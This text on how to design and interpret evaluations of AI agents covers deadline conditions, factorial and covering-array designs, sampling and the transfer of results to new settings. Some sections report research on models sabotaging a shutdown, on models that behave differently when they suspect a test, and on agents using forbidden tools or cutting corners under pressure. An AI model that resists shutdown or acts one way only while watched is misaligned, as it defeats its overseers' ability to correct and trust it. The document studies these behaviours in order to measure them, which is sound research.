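A typology lets us compare experiments by different research groups only if a label such as "time pressure" refers to the same circumstances in each experiment. Often it doesn't, because the label is only a word or two and each tester has to decide how to implement it, including the wording of the prompt, the tools and the events during the run.

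Suppose two testers both want the refund assistant to face a tight deadline. The first adds the sentence "the chat closes in two minutes" to the prompt, but lets the assistant work for as long as it likes. The second never mentions time, but ends the run after a fixed number of tool calls. Combining the two methods gives four possibilities:

| | No limit enforced | Limit enforced |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline announced | No time pressure | The run stops without warning |
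| Deadline announced | The assistant reads about a deadline that never arrives | The assistant knows the limit and can run into it |

The bottom right cell is the only one in which the assistant has to decide which checks to drop, as it would in the shop. The first tester measures how the assistant reacts to urgent wording, while the second measures how efficiently it works when it has been given no reason to hurry. An assistant could do well in one test and badly in the other, and both results would have the label "tight deadline".

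### Pressure in the prompt and pressure from the situation

Jiang and Tang make a similar distinction. In many evaluations, the pressure comes from the prompt, for instance as an urgent command or a fictional emergency, and stays the same throughout the run. They use "agentic pressure" for pressure that builds up during the run, as options disappear and following the rules takes more time or resources or becomes impossible. Two agents that use the same model can therefore face different pressure at the same point in a task if one has already spent its budget.

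They sort the sources of pressure into scarce resources, obstacles such as failing tools, and appeals from users who plead or stress how much depends on the result without changing what the task requires. The announced deadline belongs with the user appeals, and the enforced limit belongs with the scarce resources.

Jiang and Tang's own experiments don't fully separate the two kinds. They acknowledge that they applied pressure through text, such as urgency cues, with no material consequences. They regard their results as a conservative lower bound on the risk in real high-stakes work, but this doesn't follow from the design, because an agent might be more careful with real money than with money it suspects is invented. In PropensityBench, too, the deadlines exist only in the messages, since the agent's turn limit stays the same however short the announced deadline is.

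To find such mismatches, Kalaitzidis (2026) suggests in *The Evaluation Trap* asking whether a system could pass the test without the ability that the test is meant to measure. An assistant that ignores the sentence about two minutes will make all its checks and get a perfect score for care under time pressure without having to set priorities. Kalaitzidis applies this theoretical argument to a proposal for machines that learn autonomously, but the question works just as well for deadlines.

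### Time pressure for a system that does not tire

A tight deadline limits how much work a person can do, tells them that speed matters, and may make them tense or tired. The first two effects also apply to an AI agent. Testers can limit its work in minutes, steps or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and an agent that knows about a deadline can sensibly choose a quicker procedure. Tension and tiredness have no clear counterpart in an agent, and Jiang and Tang say that agentic pressure is not a psychological state of the model. Urgent wording could still affect what an agent does, because models learn from human writing, in which people in a hurry often cut corners.

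An AI agent's closest equivalent to fatigue is probably a long run. Jiang and Tang's agents satisfied fewer constraints in long runs. Rest would not help such an agent, but a fresh conversation with a short summary might, so "length of the run" is a better name for this dimension than "fatigue".

The levels need translating too. Two minutes is very little time for a shop employee, but a program might look up hundreds of orders in that time. One solution is to define tightness relative to the work:

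tightness = steps that the permitted procedure needs / steps available

If the assistant needs 8 tool calls to check and pay a claim, a limit of 16 calls gives a tightness of 0.5 and a limit of 10 gives 0.8. A limit of 6 gives 1.33, so the assistant cannot finish by the permitted procedure. This condition, a blocked path, had by far the largest effect in the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. If one evaluation sets its "tight" level just below 1 and another sets it just above, their results could differ greatly for that reason alone.

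### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether AI models resist being shut down, and much of the disagreement came from using one label for two conditions. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, so a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the series. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. The first reports explained this as a conflict of goals, in which the models put finishing the task above obeying the instruction.

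A follow-up analysis suggested that the models may simply have been unable to tell which instruction came first. It used a similar test, running Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times in each version. A run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away.

| What the instructions say about a shutdown | Shutdown arrives | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Before the task is finished | 7% |
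| It may happen, and the model must allow it | Before the task is finished | 84% |
| Allowing it takes priority over everything else | Before the task is finished | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | Before the task is finished | 100% |
| No order of priority | After the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with at least 500 runs of each.

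"Conflicting goals" had thus covered both a conflict with a stated order of priority and a conflict without one. The first reports were right that the conflict mattered, because unclear instructions did no harm once the model had finished its task. But the conflict led to resistance only when the priority was unclear, so the two dimensions interact. A strong drive to survive should have shown itself when the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced, and it did not. (With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent.)

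The follow-up's clearer instructions also told the model to keep asking for problems, because in some runs it had stopped without asking for any, so the rise from 84 to 100 per cent reflects two changes. The two groups also defined shutdown resistance differently. The first counted successful sabotage, while the second counted any delay, even if the model only looked around before it complied. When the first group tried clearer instructions, resistance fell but did not disappear. The second group tested that wording and also found it less effective than its own, so the label "clear instructions" covers several conditions too.

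Critics replied that the result fits instrumental convergence, the theory that many different goals give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. On this view, an explicit order outweighs that reason without removing it. The follow-up researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argued that the test is too sensitive to wording to reveal one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept the criticism of the original test and classify that test as confounded, which is partly why their own study changes one factor at a time.

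The transcripts suggested another problem. In a third of the non-compliant runs without advance notice of a shutdown, Gemini's output included speculation about whether the message was part of the puzzle. With advance notice, non-compliant runs were rarer, but 89 per cent of them included this speculation.

### Stressful scenarios can look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It can be a hidden dimension of a test condition, because a scenario built to be stressful may also look more like a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness that comes from the environment, such as unconvincing files, from awareness that comes from the task. The second kind may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably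 don't do yet, and a model that knows something about how people use it could reasonably be suspicious of such a task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is, so making the scenario more realistic may not reduce awareness much.

A constructed example shows how this can distort a result. Suppose the refund assistant pays 20 per cent of late claims when it takes the situation to be real and 5 per cent when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 10 per cent of calm scenarios and 60 per cent of stressful ones. If stress itself has no effect, the tester will measure

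calm: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 per cent

stressful: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 per cent

Stress appears to make the assistant more careful. Even if stress raised the rate from 20 to 30 per cent in situations that the assistant takes to be real, the measured rate would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 per cent, which would still look like an improvement.

The example assumes that suspicion makes a model behave better. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such a case in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing some of the model's internal features, such as one linked to fake or suspicious content, made it mention being tested much less and misbehave more. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent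 researcher's draft, reports effects in both directions. When the system prompt said that safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

The label "aware of being tested" also covers at least two conditions, because a model may take a request as a test of its abilities or of its boundaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and found that the model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning treated the request as a test of abilities than when it treated the request as a test of boundaries.

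Several results suggest that evaluation awareness often matters little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and others that found a compliance gap above 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. It also cites work by Knecht and others in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. By contrast, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and better safety scores. Because the results are mixed, a tester has to measure the effect for each model and cannot apply a standard correction.

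Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real user's prompt, the probe distinguished them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time at the best layer of each model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. The probe may partly respond to differences in style, because the real prompts came from everyday chats and the test prompts from benchmarks. Even so, a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real. Heidari and colleagues also report the opposite case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment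 because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Simulated users are part of the condition

In many agent evaluations, a language model plays the customer. The simulated customer can write that the chat closes in two minutes and then wait indefinitely, so the deadline is enforced only if the test software ends the chat.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested how much such details matter with 30 retail tasks, four agents and six simulators. The simulated customer wrote in English or Chinese, and Chen ran each combination three times, for a total of 4,320 runs. The customer's language made no detectable difference to overall success, but for one agent it changed the rate at which runs broke down by a factor of two to ten. In a second set of tasks, about air travel, the effect went the other way. The language of the documents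 the agent reads had a larger effect. With everything in English, 9.8 per cent of one agent's runs broke down, compared with 0.65 per cent when Chen translated only the tool descriptions into Chinese.

A simulated user who seems real to people may still lead the agent into different mistakes than a real user would. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of sessions. They picked the simulated one in 46 per cent of 312 judgements, which is close to guessing. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) checks for different mistakes by comparing the kinds of failure as well as the success rate, which was 61 per cent with real users. Suppose real customers cause failures by leaving out the purchase date, and simulated ones by changing their minds. The success rates could be identical, but a developer who studied the simulated failures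 would fix the wrong problem.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the most direct check, which is to replace the simulated users with people and keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same. Any systematic difference in the results must then come from the users.

### Several versions of each level

Testers should build each level in several ways because details of an implementation can matter so much. The refund assistant's deadline could be a customer's remark, a timer in the chat window or a limit on tool calls, all equally tight. In PropensityBench, giving a tool a harmless-sounding name raised failure rates. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could see how much their results depended on the task only because they had built every variant in seven tasks.

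The gain in precision is easy to estimate. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true failure rate between implementations, k the number of implementations, p the average failure rate and N the total number of runs, divided equally. The standard error of the estimated average is then approximately

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 20 per cent, τ = 10 percentage points and 200 runs in total, the standard error is 10.4 points if all the runs use one implementation and 5.3 points if they are split evenly across five. Running the single implementation 2,000 times would reduce its standard error only to 10.0 points.

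### Checking that the test produced the condition

A tester should also confirm that each version produced the intended condition. The tester can check the log to see whether the assistant reached an enforced limit. If a deadline was announced, the tester can ask the model after the run when the chat was due to close. Running a simple program that follows the permitted procedure can show whether the procedure can be completed and how many steps it takes.

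Chen used an automatic check of this kind, which admitted a group of runs only if the documents meant to be in Chinese matched the approved translation and the others were the English originals. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, compared several models as simulated users by how often they made errors that affected the result. It included a weaker agent because a simulator might behave well only with capable agents.

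Evaluators also need to test their scoring on cases with known answers. Chen's software originally read the shop's database after the benchmark had overwritten it with the correct solution, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. Correcting the error lowered overall success from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent and changed which agent scored highest.

### Agreement between raters

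To test whether two evaluations use a label in the same way, researchers can mix their scenarios, hide where each one came from, and have two people sort them by a written definition. If most answers are "slack", the raters will often agree by chance, as in the coding of benchmarks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

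Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 scenarios "tight" and agree on 86:

| | Rater B: tight | Rater B: slack |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: tight | 3 | 7 |
| Rater A: slack | 7 | 83 |

By chance, the two raters would both say "tight" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of scenarios and both say "slack" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, so pₑ is 0.82. They actually agree on 86 per cent, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22. Of the 17 scenarios that at least one of them called tight, they agree on only 3.

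Kappa also depends on how common each level is. If both raters had called half the scenarios tight and still agreed on 86, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.72. Researchers should therefore publish the full table with the coefficient. If the agreement figure from Barres and colleagues covers all yes-or-no answers, their repeated coding of benchmarks has a kappa of about 0.57 by the same calculation.

A low kappa often means that the definition is too vague. For example, "Tight means that the permitted procedure needs more than 80 per cent of the available steps" leaves less room for interpretation than "the agent is under time pressure". High agreement shows only that people classify the scenarios consistently. Two scenarios that both raters call tight can still affect an agent differently, and the only way to find out is to run the agent on them.

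## Which combinations of conditions should be run?

With three levels per dimension, two dimensions make 9 combinations, four make 81 and eight make 3⁸ = 6,561. Running all 6,561 once may be cheap, at about $1,200 if each run costs about 18 cents, as in *Instrumental Choices*. Writing and checking a realistic scenario for each combination would cost far more, so most testers have to settle for a subset.

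### Changing one dimension at a time

Suppose the refund assistant has the following true failure rates, which the tester does not know:

| | Objectives agree | Objectives conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Slack deadline | 1% | 4% |
| Tight deadline | 2% | 20% |

The simplest design starts from a baseline, here the top left cell, and changes one dimension at a time. The tester finds that a tight deadline adds 1 point and conflicting objectives add 3. If the effects simply add up, the assistant should fail in 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 per cent of cases when both conditions are present. The true rate is 20 per cent, and the missing 15 points are the interaction:

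interaction = 20 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 15 points

Multiplying the effects, as SPAR-H does, gives 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 per cent, which is still 12 points too low. The tester can find out which rule, if either, is right only by running the fourth cell. *Instrumental Choices* is also missing the cell that combines critical stakes with a blocked path.

With eight dimensions at three levels each, a design that varies one dimension at a time from a baseline needs 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 cells. There are 28 pairs of dimensions with nine combinations of levels each, or 252 pairs of levels. The 17 cells include 140 of these, but none of the 112 in which both dimensions differ from the baseline.

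### Running every cell

A full factorial design runs every cell, so it can reveal any interaction if each cell gets enough runs. A single run in the bottom right cell, where the failure rate is 20 per cent, would show no failure four times in five. With n independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 14 (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). Fourteen runs in each of 6,561 cells would make 91,854 runs and cost about $16,000, excluding the cost of the scenarios.

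A tester who runs each cell once can still learn about individual levels and pairs of levels by averaging over the other dimensions. In a grid of 6,561 runs, each level occurs in 2,187 runs and each pair of levels in 729. If a tight deadline combined with conflicting objectives causes failures whatever the levels of the other six dimensions, the tester will see this clearly across 729 runs. But if a failure requires a particular level of every dimension, only one run could reveal it.

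### Running a fraction of the grid

A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. Suppose the tester adds a third dimension, whether the order record is complete, but can afford only four of the eight cells. The standard choice is a half in which every pair of levels occurs exactly once:

| Deadline | Objectives | Order record | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Agree | Incomplete | 1% |
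| Tight | Agree | Complete | 2% |
| Slack | Conflict | Complete | 4% |
| Tight | Conflict | Incomplete | 20% |

In this example, the completeness of the record has no effect on the failure rate. Yet in the chosen cells, the average rate is 10.5 per cent with incomplete records and 3 per cent with complete ones, so the tester will conclude that missing data adds 7.5 percentage points. The difference is half of the interaction between the deadline and the objectives. Statisticians call this aliasing. The two effects vary together in the chosen cells, so the results cannot separate them, but running the other four cells would make that possible.

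For eight dimensions with three levels each, 27 runs are enough for a balanced design. The tester crosses three dimensions fully (3³ = 27) and uses a fixed rule to calculate the levels of the other five from those three, so that each pair of levels from any two dimensions occurs three times. This design measures the separate effect of each dimension well if interactions between dimensions are small. The experiments on pressure and blocked paths suggest interactions may not be small for AI agents.

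Slivkoff and Gallant (2020), in *Design of Complex Experiments Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, point out that fractional factorials only scale to fairly small numbers of dimensions and that standard designs handle practical constraints poorly. In the shop, for example, a manager cannot approve a refund within a minute if no manager is on duty. For experiments on the brain, they recommend writing the requirements as equations and inequalities, then having a program search for the best design. A tester could give each cell a whole-number variable for how often to run it, set the impossible cells to zero, require each remaining pair of levels to appear at least twice, and minimise the total cost.

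### Covering every pair

If the aim is only to try every pair of levels from different dimensions at least once, the tester can use a covering array, a table with one row per run and one column per dimension in which any two columns contain every combination of their levels. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found that 12 runs are enough for seven dimensions with three levels each, but not for eight. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 13 as the minimum for eight. These 13 runs cover all 252 pairs, whereas the 17 runs of the one-at-a-time design miss 112.

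Covering larger combinations takes many more runs. The figures for three, four and six dimensions are the best that Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues had found by 2010, so smaller arrays may exist:

| Combinations covered (eight dimensions, three levels) | Runs |
|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 13 |
| Every combination of three | at most 42 |
| Every combination of four | at most 141 |
| Every combination of six | at most 1,152 |
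| Every cell | 6,561 |

If the dimensions have unequal numbers of levels, the two with the most levels determine the minimum number of runs that could suffice, as Colbourn explains in a survey. A dimension with five levels and another with four require at least 20 runs, because each run contains only one of their 20 combinations. Testers rarely need to construct an array themselves, because the US standards institute NIST offers more than 20,000 ready-made ones. However, Grömping warns in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some of these are much larger than the best known array for the same purpose.

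Covering arrays are popular in software testing, where a faulty combination of settings often fails every time. An AI agent that fails only some of the time needs more runs. In a 13-run array, a given pair of levels occurs only 1.4 times on average, so the tester would probably miss the assistant's 20 per cent failure rate. Fourteen such arrays, or 182 runs, would include every pair at least 14 times. The tester should relabel the levels from one array to the next, so that each pair occurs with different levels of the other six dimensions.

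A covering array is also poor for identifying causes. Each run contains 28 pairs of levels, and a failure could come from any of them, from a larger combination, or from chance. To find the cause, the tester needs a small factorial design for the pairs that look suspicious.

### Dividing the runs between cells

The figure that the shop's manager wants depends on how common each cell is. Suppose the shop has counted its claims and found that 70 per cent have a slack deadline and agreeing objectives, 20 per cent only a tight deadline, 8 per cent only conflicting objectives, and 2 per cent both. The overall failure rate is then

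0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.82 per cent

The last cell holds 2 per cent of the claims but produces 22 per cent of the failures (0.40 / 1.82).

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the claims into groups, here the four cells, and fixes the number of runs in each. One option is to follow the deployment mix and another is to give every cell the same number. The statistician Jerzy Neyman derived a third in 1934, which gives the most precise overall average for a fixed number of runs. If w is a cell's share of the mix, p its failure rate and σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of a single run, then

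runs in a cell = total runs × wσ / (sum of wσ over all cells)

For the last cell, wσ is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The sum of wσ over all four cells is 0.1213, so this cell gets 1,000 × 0.008 / 0.1213 ≈ 66 runs. The table compares the three options, with standard errors in percentage points.

| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack deadline, objectives agree | 700 runs | 250 | 574 |
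| Tight deadline, objectives agree | 200 | 250 | 231 |
| Slack deadline, objectives conflict | 80 | 250 | 129 |
| Tight deadline, objectives conflict | 20 | 250 | 66 |
| Standard error, last cell | 8.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Standard error, weighted average | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Standard error, interaction | 9.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

Moving from proportional to equal numbers raises the standard error of the average by only 0.08 points, but cuts that of the last cell by more than 6. With proportional numbers, the fifteen-point interaction is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance, but with equal numbers it is 5 standard errors.

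With equal numbers, forgetting to weight the results would greatly overstate the rate the manager will see, because the plain average of the four rates is 6.75 per cent, nearly four times that rate.

Neyman's rule also requires the failure rates, which the tester is trying to find out. A small pilot can supply rough values, but 25 pilot runs in the first cell have a 78 per cent chance of showing no failures (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). The cell's estimated σ is then zero, and the rule assigns it no further runs, even though it has 70 per cent of the claims. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each cell's pilot results prevents this.

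Setting a separate number of runs for each of 6,561 cells is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to stratify by the two or three dimensions most likely to matter and let the others vary as they do in real claims.

### Many scenarios or many repeats

The calculation of 14 runs assumes that they are independent samples of the cell, so 14 runs of the same late, rushed claim do not qualify. A failure rate of 20 per cent could mean that the assistant fails one time in five on every claim, or that it always fails on one fifth of claims, say those from customers who mention a bereavement, and never on the rest. In the second case, a tester who runs one claim 14 times has an 80 per cent chance of seeing no failure. With 14 different claims, the chance of missing the problem is 4.4 per cent in both cases.

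Repeats are useful later, if one of the 14 claims fails. Running that claim another ten times shows whether the assistant always fails on it or only sometimes. A developer needs to know this because a consistent failure probably has something to do with the claim's wording or facts.

### Sampling the whole design space

Sociologists have sampled combinations of conditions for decades. In a factorial survey, a method that Peter Rossi and his colleagues developed, people judge short descriptions of a person or situation, called vignettes. Researchers vary each dimension of the vignettes at random and show each respondent only a few of the possible combinations. Because the dimensions vary independently across the whole sample, regression can estimate how much weight people give to each. Researchers usually remove combinations that make no sense, such as a surgeon who left school at twelve.

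A tester can fill a template for refund claims in the same way. But the assistant should act on the claims instead of just judging them, because its actions may not match its judgments. In PropensityBench, models often used a tool that they recognised as forbidden when asked.

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* that broad sampling should be the normal way to run experiments on human behaviour. The title refers to psychologist Allen Newell's 1973 complaint that his colleagues settled one yes-or-no question at a time and the answers never combined into a broader understanding. Almaatouq and colleagues attribute this to each study fixing many conditions without recording them systematically, so when two studies disagree, nobody can tell whether one is wrong or the conditions differed.

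Their alternative, integrative experiment design, begins with a list of every dimension on which experiments about a question might differ, including who takes part. Each possible experiment is a point in this design space. Researchers sample points, fit a model that predicts the results at all the others, and test the model on new points. One of their examples is a study by Baribault and others that retested an earlier experiment's finding that cues people cannot consciously see affect their decisions. The study randomly varied 16 features of the experiment across nearly 5,000 small versions and found an effect only where the cue was visible.

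A larger test of the approach used public goods games. Each player receives some coins and decides how many to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among the players. In some versions, players can also pay to punish each other. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether punishment leaves groups better off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 participants and varied 14 parameters, such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They first ran 320 conditions once each, in pairs with and without punishment. They chose these conditions with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. They cite earlier work showing that, for a fixed number of observations, models with interactions are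 most accurate when the observations cover many conditions instead of repeating a few. They then drew 20 new pairs at random and ran each condition 8 to 12 times to check their models' predictions.

On average, punishment raised contributions but lowered the groups' earnings. In the 20 new pairs, its effect on a standardised measure of earnings ranged from a fall of 44 per cent to a rise of 29 per cent. As the extremes of 20 noisy estimates, these figures probably exaggerate the true range, but statistical tests indicated that the differences between conditions were larger than chance would produce. Interactions were common. For instance, longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. The impact of a punishment relative to its cost hardly helped to predict the result, though one might expect it to be important.

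The best model was a regression that included every pair of parameters. For the new conditions, it explained 53 per cent of the variance in earnings with punishment, compared with always predicting the average. The pooled forecasts of 53 academics explained 2 per cent and those of 500 laypeople 5 per cent, and none of these 553 people individually did better than the model. But with only 20 test cases, the confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics just includes zero. The model and the people also had data on earnings without punishment in each group setting. Some of the 53 per cent may therefore reflect that settings with high earnings without punishment also tend to have high earnings with it.

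The study has since appeared in *Science*. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school of two of its authors, calls it the first empirical demonstration of integrative experiment design.

### Objections to integrative design

The journal printed 31 commentaries with the proposal by Almaatouq and colleagues. One objects that nobody can choose the dimensions of a design space objectively, so researchers would build their assumptions into the space, and results from different spaces might be even harder to compare. Musslick and colleagues warn that the approach could commit researchers to one kind of experiment when they should still be exploring others. Another commentary argues that puzzling, inconsistent results are normal in experimental science, and that researchers resolve them by improving their instruments and removing disturbances.

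Almaatouq and colleagues had answered some of this in their article. The first version of a design space does not have to be right. If two experiments at the same point give different results, an important dimension is missing, and if changing a dimension never changes the results, researchers can drop it. They also accept that experiments that vary one factor at a time can show that an effect exists and help identify the dimensions when a topic is new.

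This answer works better for superfluous dimensions than for missing ones, because a missing dimension produces conflicting results only if experiments differ on it. If the payment system works in every test of refund assistants, it can't cause two tests to disagree. Musslick's warning also applies to AI evaluation, where a program can easily turn one template into thousands of scenarios. If the template is unrealistic or the scoring is faulty, as in Chen's shop, all of those scenarios share the fault.

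Cost is a weaker objection to sampling many conditions when testing AI agents than when testing people. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that one integrative study might cost $2 million and replace a research programme that costs tens of millions, though these are rough figures from supporters of the method. An evaluator who pays cents per run can sample hundreds of conditions for less than a day's wages.

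### Letting results choose the next test

Twenty dimensions with two levels each give more than a million cells, so even a large random sample covers very little of the space. Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose which cells to run next. The tester runs a few cells at random and fits a model that predicts the failure rate from the conditions. The next batch is either the cells where the predictions are least certain, to improve the model, or the cells where the predicted failure rate is highest, to find failures. The tester then refits the model and repeats the process.

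Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, tried a version of this on people. Participants guessed 50 times whether the next outcome would be 0 or 1. The outcomes came from a process that switches between two hidden states, so four numbers define a task: the chance of a 1 in each state and the chance of leaving each state. The study used 14 tasks with 100 participants each.

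It began with a task in which each outcome was independent of the last. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the participants, then searched for the task with the largest regret:

regret = accuracy of an ideal learner − accuracy of the imitation

The researchers assumed that people adapt well to most tasks. If so, people will do better than the network imitating them on a task where it does badly, and their choices will reveal a strategy missing from the earlier data. They ran the selected task with new participants, retrained the network on all the data and searched again. People did outperform the network on each selected task. The first task was an almost perfect alternation of 0 and 1, and later ones included long stable periods with rare switches. The fifth mirrored the second, which suggested that the search had run out of new kinds of task.

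Networks trained on the selected tasks had a smaller worst-case error than networks trained on the same number of random tasks. But the comparison favours the adaptive method, because the test set consisted of all the tasks in the study, including the five that the search had selected for being difficult to predict, which the networks trained on random tasks had never seen. A fairer check used two new sequences, and the adaptively trained network again matched people's choices more closely, despite having a third less data. However, Godara and colleagues had partly hand-picked these sequences, so the evidence that the method generalises is still limited. They add that the selected tasks were often so predictable that different participants provided much the same information, which could become a bigger problem with more dimensions.

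Adaptive search can overstate the failure rate even of the cells it selects, because it also selects cells that failed often by chance. Suppose the tester runs 100 cells ten times each and the true failure rate is 10 per cent in all of them. There is still a 72 per cent chance that at least one cell will show four or more failures. The tester can correct for this by running the worst cells again with new scenarios and using only the new results to estimate their rates.

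The tester can search for failures without making the manager's estimate much less precise. Out of 1,000 runs, the tester could use 182 for the fourteen covering arrays. If the results suggest that deadlines and conflicting objectives contribute to failures, the tester could then give each of the four cells 100 runs and divide the remaining 418 according to the deployment mix. All 818 of these runs should use new claims in which the other six dimensions vary as they do in the shop. With the failure rates assumed above, the standard error is 3.8 points for the last cell and 0.44 for the weighted average. If all 1,000 runs were divided according to the mix, the standard errors would be 8.9 and 0.41.

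## When does a result carry over to an untested setting?

The refund assistant's failure rate of 1.82 per cent describes one shop. Suppose the owner opens a second shop, where more customers are in a hurry and more of them claim late. The tester may not have to repeat the runs. If the failure rate in each cell stays the same, the expected rate at any site is

expected failure rate = Σ (share of cell × failure rate in cell)

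Statisticians call this reweighting. The tester keeps the rates from the first site and replaces the shares:

| | Failure rate | Share at first site | Share at second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack deadline, objectives agree | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Tight deadline, objectives agree | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Slack deadline, objectives conflict | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Tight deadline, objectives conflict | 20% | 2% | 20% |
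| Expected failure rate | | 1.82% | 5.7% |

The assistant is the same, but the owner should expect about three times as many failures per claim.

How the tester divided the original runs matters more for the second site than for the first. If 1,000 runs followed the first site's mix, only 20 fell in the last cell, and the estimate for the second site has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. With 250 runs in each cell, the standard error is 0.65 points. The two designs were almost equally precise for the first site, so equal numbers are the safer choice if the result may be applied to other sites.

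Now suppose that the assistant can ask a manager about a doubtful claim. At the first site, the manager answers within a minute. At the second, an answer takes a day, which is no help in a chat that closes in two minutes, and the assistant fails on 40 per cent of claims in the last cell instead of 20. If the other rates stay the same, the true rate at the second site is

0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 40 = 9.7 per cent

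Reweighting still gives 5.7 per cent. The shares are correct, so counting claims more carefully would not help. The typology has no dimension for approval, so it puts claims with fast and slow approvals in the same cell.

The tester can at least calculate how much a surprise of this kind could matter. The other three cells contribute 1.7 points at the second site, so the total there must lie between 1.7 and 21.7 per cent, whatever the last cell's rate. A ten-point error in that rate changes the total by two points at the second site but only 0.2 points at the first.

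### The assumptions behind reweighting

Reweighting requires that each cell has the same failure rate in both settings, and that the tester has run every cell that occurs in the new one. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out a general theory of when a causal result can move from one setting to another, which they call transportability. In its simplest form, their transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all values of z

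P stands for probabilities in the tested setting and P\* for those in the new one. In the shop example, x is the use of this assistant, y is a failure and z is the cell. do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately, as a tester does. Observing shops that already use the assistant would give weaker evidence, because they may differ from other shops in ways that also affect failures. Only P\*(z), the deployment mix, has to come from the new setting.

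Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to decide whether the formula applies. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, and a square points to each variable that may work differently in the two settings. The formula applies if the only square points to the mix of cells. In the shop, a second square points to approval time, which affects failures even among claims in the same cell, so the formula does not apply.

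The tester can fix this by including approval time in z and running late, rushed claims with a simulated delay of one day. The assistant fails on 40 per cent of these, and the tester gets the correct total of 9.7 per cent without running anything at the second site. However, a tester who has not thought of approval time will not learn of it from the diagram. Leaving out a square means assuming that the two settings are alike in that respect, and only knowledge of the sites can justify that assumption.

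The other requirement, that the tests include every cell in the new setting, is easier to check. Researchers in combinatorial testing, including Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of NIST, proposed a measure for this called set-difference combinatorial coverage. They wanted to anticipate how well a machine-learning model trained on one data set would work on another. The measure is

combinations of levels that occur only in the new setting / all combinations that occur in the new setting

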